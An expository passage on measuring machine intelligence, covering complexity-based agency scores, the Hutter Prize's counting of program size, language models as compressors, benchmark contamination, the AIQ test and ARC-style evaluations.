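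Flipping coins easily produces a complex policy, but Kosoy expects most complex policies to have little agency. A still unproven conjecture is that if a computable process generates policies at random, their average score can't be much higher than the complexity of the process. One reason to believe it is that searching for a goal that makes a random policy look good gives no net gain. Among about 1,000 goals, we might find one for which the policy is in the top thousandth, which is worth about 10 bits, but picking out that goal also takes about 10 bits.

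It is also unclear how evenly scores are spread and how high a small machine can score. A machine with n internal states has a complexity of at most n log n, up to a constant factor, so its score has the same limit. Kosoy asks whether any machines come close to this limit.

### Low complexity as a sign of a goal

Another proposal seems to contradict Kosoy's, because it treats low complexity as a sign that a policy has a goal. It compares policies with a random lookup table. For a maze of a million squares and four possible moves, a random table takes about 2 million bits. A policy trained to reach the exit might need only 10,000 bits for the training algorithm and 200 for a rule that rewards the exit and slightly penalises every other square. Given the map of a larger maze, the same 10,200 bits also produce a policy for it, whereas the table needs another entry for every added square.

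"It is trying to reach the exit" is a short description of what the policy does in many mazes. A random table has no short description, and neither does a policy trained on a reward that assigns an unrelated value to each square.

An agent that always takes the same action is simpler still, yet few people would say that it has a goal. Supporters of the proposal agree, and suggest that it lacks a goal either because it does nothing to protect its ability to keep taking that action if something interferes, or because its supposed goal concerns only its own output and not the world. Both suggestions add a requirement that complexity doesn't measure, so low complexity can't be sufficient for having a goal.

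The two proposals are compatible because they compare the policy with different things. The maze policy is far simpler than a random table, but it could still be more complex than its 200-bit goal. Kosoy's score counts only complexity beyond that of the goal and prior, and only if no simpler policy performs as well. The constant-action agent has almost no complexity, so it scores close to zero.

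## Deciding whether to charge for size in tests of real AI systems

Nobody can compute Υ or Kosoy's score for a real AI system. An evaluator has a limited number of test items and a program or set of network weights whose size in bytes is easy to measure. Before penalising that size, the evaluator should find out whether the system's builders could have known the items, how much space the answers would take, and whether anyone can produce new items of the same kind.

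New test items are the best protection against stored answers. If the test must use items the builders already know, a size penalty helps only when the stored answers are large compared with the systems themselves.

A typical multiple-choice benchmark doesn't meet that condition. The answers to 1,000 questions with four options each take up 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. A table that also stores a 40-bit fingerprint of each question's text, so that the question can be identified, takes up about 5 kilobytes. A language model with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes. If a penalty proportional to size lowered the table's score by one percentage point, it would lower the model's by about 380,000. Nobody could tell from the size of the model's file whether the model contained the table.

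### A contest that counts the program

A size penalty works well when the test is a gigabyte of text, which takes up far more space than an answer key. Since 2006, Marcus Hutter has sponsored a compression contest in which everyone knows the whole test in advance. Entrants must compress the current file, enwik9, which is the first gigabyte of an English Wikipedia dump, so that a program can restore it exactly. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* explains that the contest rewards compression because a program has to find regularities in text to compress it well, and finding them is closely related to acting intelligently.

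The Hutter Prize rules count the program's size because a decompressor could contain the file it is meant to reproduce. Entrants submit a compressor and an archive that unpacks itself without other input, and their score is the combined size of the two. Each program must finish in about 50 hours on the organisers' test machine, with at most 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. A new record must be at least 1% smaller than the last, and the winner receives €5,000 for each 1% of improvement.

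Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the current record of 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024. Their program, fx2-cmix, improved on the previous record by 1.59% and earned them €7,950.

The prize does count some code twice, because the score includes both the compressor and the decompressor. The two have to make the same predictions, so they usually share most of their code. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file without counting the compressor. It lists fx2-cmix at 110,351,665 bytes, so counting the compressor as well adds only about 0.4%.

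Counting the program's size stops entrants from gaining by storing the text inside it, but they can still specialise. The rules allow programs that fail on every file except enwik9. The notes for *fx2-cmix* list a transformation designed for Wikipedia and a new order for the articles. Each such feature has to save more bytes than its code adds, so it must exploit a real regularity in the file, but it may be useless on other text. The penalty also keeps the knowledge built into programs small. One component of *cmix-obias*, a later submission, comes with weights that the entrant trained in advance, which take up only 23,002 bytes.

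### Language models with and without their weights

A trained language model can compress text by predicting each next word or fragment, much as the learner in the coin example predicted flips. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2023) explores this link between prediction and compression. But in *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) defines the length of the compressed message on the assumption that the receiver already has the model.

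Counting a model's weights can reverse a ranking. Qin and Zhang compressed about a megabyte of Wikipedia text to 0.742 bits per byte using SmolLM2-360M, a small language model with 360 million parameters. Mahoney's figures put gzip, a widely used compression program, at about 2.92 bits per byte on a longer extract from the same source. The table applies gzip's rate to the shorter text and assumes two bytes for each of the model's parameters.

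| Compressor | Compressed text | Program or weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.10 MB | about 720 MB | about 720 MB |
| gzip | 0.38 MB | 0.04 MB | 0.42 MB |

The other program's compressed text is almost four times as large as the model's if the model's weights are left out. If the weights are included, the model's total is about 1,700 times as large as the other program's. This second ratio depends heavily on the amount of text. If both programs kept compressing at these rates, the space the model saved over the other program would equal the model's own size after about 2.7 gigabytes of text.

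Larger models need much more data to make up for their size. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay that praises the contest's logic but says it has had almost no influence on AI, gives the example of a model that is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte. The larger model breaks even after about 800 terabytes of data. On a one-gigabyte file, the prize's rules would make GPT-5 "stupider than a cat", according to the essay.

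Counting the program's size rarely matters among ordinary compressors. One exception in Mahoney's table is pcompress, which would rank 32nd by compressed file size alone but falls to 36th when its 1.37-megabyte decompressor is included.

An evaluator can reasonably leave out the weights when measuring how much a model has learned about language in general. *tufazip* (He, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that language models' average benchmark scores correlate closely with how well they compress outside text. But a model may compress a text well because it has memorised it. When that is possible, the evaluator has to count the weights or use text written after the model was trained.

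The compressor tufazip, written by He, shows how a neural network can do well even when its installed weights count toward its size. It starts with a 34-million-parameter model that he trained beforehand and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. The program copies that model's two layers into twelve to make a 163-million-parameter network, which it keeps training as it compresses the file. The decompressor repeats the same training, so it never needs a copy of the final weights.

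Tufazip's total for enwik9 is 105,388,353 bytes, including the decompressor and the starting weights. That is about 5 megabytes less than Mahoney's figure for fx2-cmix, and it put tufazip second on his benchmark in September 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that by November a dozen hybrid compressors could do better, though none of them relied on a neural network alone. Tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 graphics processors and about a week, so it can't win the Hutter Prize.

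Adding the final weights to tufazip's score would count the same information twice, because the network learned most of what they contain while compressing the file. Only the 4.33 megabytes of starting weights should count separately. At two bytes per parameter, the final weights take up 326 megabytes, and including them would raise tufazip's total to about 431 megabytes, more than gzip's 323.

Choi's definition of a system's length is ambiguous. For a computer in general, Choi counts what is on its tape before it starts, which would mean tufazip's starting weights. But for a neural network Choi counts all the weights, which makes the finished network about 75 times as long. The right figure depends on when the test begins.

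### What a tool contributes

Qin and Zhang's measure counts only the message for each item, not the model, tools or documents that the sender and receiver share. Qin and Zhang define a component's value as the average number of bits it removes from that message.

The results show which components would still look useful if their size counted against them. The last column gives each average saving multiplied by the number of items in the experiment.

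| Component | Bits without it | Bits with it | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that reverses text | 2.877 per byte | 0.742 per byte | about 280,000 bytes |
| List of legal chess moves | 9.828 per move | 6.545 per move | about 2,460 bytes |
| Related protein sequences | 200.65 per sequence | 116.80 per sequence | about 1,050 bytes |
| Relevant documents | 24.46 per answer | 6.17 per answer | about 230 bytes |

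In the text experiment, each line of a Wikipedia extract was written backwards, and the tool reversed it. A few lines of code can do that, so a size penalty would hardly reduce the tool's value. The chess experiment covered 6,005 moves from 100 games. If the code that lists legal moves took up 10 kilobytes, its benefit would offset the size penalty after about 24,000 moves, four times the number in the experiment.

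The documents would do much worse if their size were counted. For each of 100 questions, the system received two passages containing the evidence for the answer. These passages removed three quarters of the bits needed to encode the answers, but that saved only 230 bytes in total, far less than the 200 passages take up even when compressed. A stored library can only save more space than it uses if many questions draw on the same documents. Irrelevant passages shortened the average encoded answer by just 2.95 bits and made 24 of the 100 longer.

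Even without counting size, measuring performance in bits can show progress that a success rate would miss. Raising a system's chance of success from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10) saves 90 bits, although the system would still fail almost every time. The experiments are small, and Qin and Zhang warn against applying the numbers to deployed systems.

Their measure also leaves out computation, which can replace information in the message. In another experiment, the sender reduced a short story to a summary from which the receiver could generate a story with the same plot. When the sender tried only one summary, messages averaged 292.1 bits. Choosing the best of 64 summaries cut the average to 127.5 bits.

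Qin and Zhang limit program length when they ask how well any possible program could use a given model and set of tools. Without a limit, they say, someone could write a program that already contains the knowledge the model should supply. The same reason applies to any test in which entrants choose their own software, because entrants could put the answers in that software.

### Drawing new tasks from a random program

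Tests that generate new tasks don't need to count an agent's size to stop it from storing the answers. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces one such test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which estimates a version of Υ by running agents in randomly chosen environments.

The environments are programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces a random symbol. The test generates each program by picking instructions at random until it picks an end marker. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so the sampling favours simple environments and nobody has to calculate K. At each step the program reads the agent's latest actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, then an observation. The test discards programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond.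 It also runs each program twice, once with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.

Legg and Veness compared six agents. The simplest, apart from one that acts at random, was Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Three others used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures. Each test ran every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs much more computing, on 10,000 sampled programs.

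After 100,000 steps per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, with the random agent and Freq at the bottom, the three Q-learners in the middle and MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, and attempts to fix this failed. Legg and Veness think its complex model takes longer to learn. If so, its score in short runs already reflects the extra time it needs to learn that model.

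They also varied MC-AIXI's power. Simulating more futures consistently raised its score. Letting it learn a larger model made no noticeable difference beyond a certain size, although the error bars were wide and longer runs might have changed the result.

The rankings stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation. Those are small changes to a single reference machine, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would rank on a very different one.

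Random sampling doesn't guarantee that every task is new. Nearly 40% of the valid programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the test can draw the same program more than once. There are only about 66,000 possible programs of up to five instructions, so a builder could work out good responses to all of them and store the results in a table. At 30 instructions there are more than 10^28 possible programs, which is far too many to store. An evaluator who suspects that an agent uses such a table should report the results for long programs separately, because the table would raise the overall AIQ but not the score on long programs.

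### Benchmarks that have leaked

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a system's training data. The system then works partly as a lookup table. If it has stored the answers to a share m of the questions and can solve a share s of the rest, then

score = m + (1 − m) × s.

A system that has stored 30% of the answers and can solve half of the remaining questions scores 65%. On new questions of the same difficulty, it would score 50%. An evaluator who has both scores can calculate the share of answers stored: (0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30.

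The calculation works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones and there are enough of them. With 200 new questions and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone typically shifts the score by about 3.5 percentage points. A 15-point drop would therefore be convincing, but chance could easily explain a 3-point drop.

Keeping questions private prevents systems from storing them, but builders can still exploit repeated attempts. Suppose they submit 1,000 versions of a system to the same 200 private questions. If every version has a true success rate of 50% and their results vary independently, the best one should score about 61% by luck. The evaluator can correct this by retesting the winner on a new set of questions. A size penalty wouldn't help, because the winner need not be larger than the other versions.

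*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* recommends testing systems on text written after entrants submit them. The organisers would use the changes people made to Wikipedia after the submissions, and would limit computing but not the size of the model. The essay also proposes giving every entrant the current champion's predictions. Anyone could then match the champion by copying those predictions, so entrants would earn credit only for improving on them.

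This would allow large models to compete without rewarding them for memorising the test. They could still benefit from extensive stored knowledge, because knowing more about the world makes it easier to predict the text that will appear on Wikipedia next month. That benefit is welcome if the goal is a useful predictor, but a measure of learning ability would need to take the stored knowledge into account.

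### Discounting what a system already knew

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. As summarised by He, the definition treats intelligence as how effectively a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new abilities. Suppose two systems with the same prior knowledge master an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after 10,000. Under this definition, the faster learner is more intelligent. A system that already had the game's best moves stored has not acquired a new skill when it plays them.

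Program length is only a rough guide to prior knowledge. A 5-kilobyte program can't contain more than 5 kilobytes of knowledge, but a 2-gigabyte program may contain very little that helps with a particular game. Chollet's definition counts only knowledge that helps, so gigabytes of irrelevant data shouldn't lower a system's score. But relevant knowledge is much harder to measure than file size, especially if the builders don't publish their training data.

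Chollet's best-known test, ARC, shows the solver a few examples of a grid before and after a hidden rule changes it. The solver has to infer the rule, so having seen many other puzzles should help less than it does in an ordinary exam. ARC's successors are now used in an annual contest that includes visual puzzles and interactive games. According to APA-OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning team, in December 2026 the contest awarded its main prize for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for the first time. Yi-Chia Chen, working with the Austrian non-profit Fields Model Initiative, finished first among 3,543 teams.

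A contest ranking doesn't show how much relevant knowledge each system had at the start. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) argue that ARC's puzzles follow human visual conventions, such as treating touching cells as one object, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with those conventions. They designed an experiment that lets them control what the system has seen.

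Gangloff and Hůla's puzzles resemble Sudoku on a six-by-six grid. Each symbol appears once in every row and column, and each "world" adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. They trained a small network on 2,000 puzzles from each of 500 worlds, conveying the extra rules through either a short symbolic description or two solved examples. A version that received no information about the extra rules still solved 61% of new puzzles from familiar worlds, so a score of 61% on those puzzles is no evidence that a system has used the descriptions or examples.

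When the test worlds combined familiar rules in new ways, the network given descriptions solved 99% of the puzzles and the network given examples solved 95%. Harder tests used new rules. For instance, a rule might link the first and last rows by an offset of 3 when training had linked those rows only by other offsets and had used an offset of 3 only for other rows. When some parts of a new rule had never appeared together in training, the network given examples still did better than the one given no information, but the network given descriptions did worse.

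None of these test puzzles had appeared in training, so checking for exact copies would have found no difference between the levels of novelty. An evaluator needs to report how the new items differ from what the system has seen. Gangloff and Hůla also kept the test puzzles fixed while gradually adding relevant worlds to the training set, which showed how much the network's skill depended on that experience. They found that exposure to related combinations of rules mattered more than the network's size. Few evaluators can retrain a large commercial model this way, but they can run the experiment on small models.

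### Short programs that pass narrow tests

A small program can also do well on a test without having broad ability. Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a 960-line program that reached human-level scores on IQ tests. At 40 characters a line, it would be about 38 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of the size of tufazip's starting weights. Any size penalty mild enough to let a language model compete would barely lower the program's score, and a harsher one would rank the program above the language model.

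People also did no better than a simple algorithm on a different kind of test. In experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which Legg and Veness describe, people and a basic Q-learning program explored small environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of these environments suited the algorithm.

New questions of the same types wouldn't reveal the limits of Sanghi and Dowe's program either, if its methods work on those types in general. An evaluator would have to add kinds of task the program has no method for, such as holding a conversation or learning an unfamiliar game.
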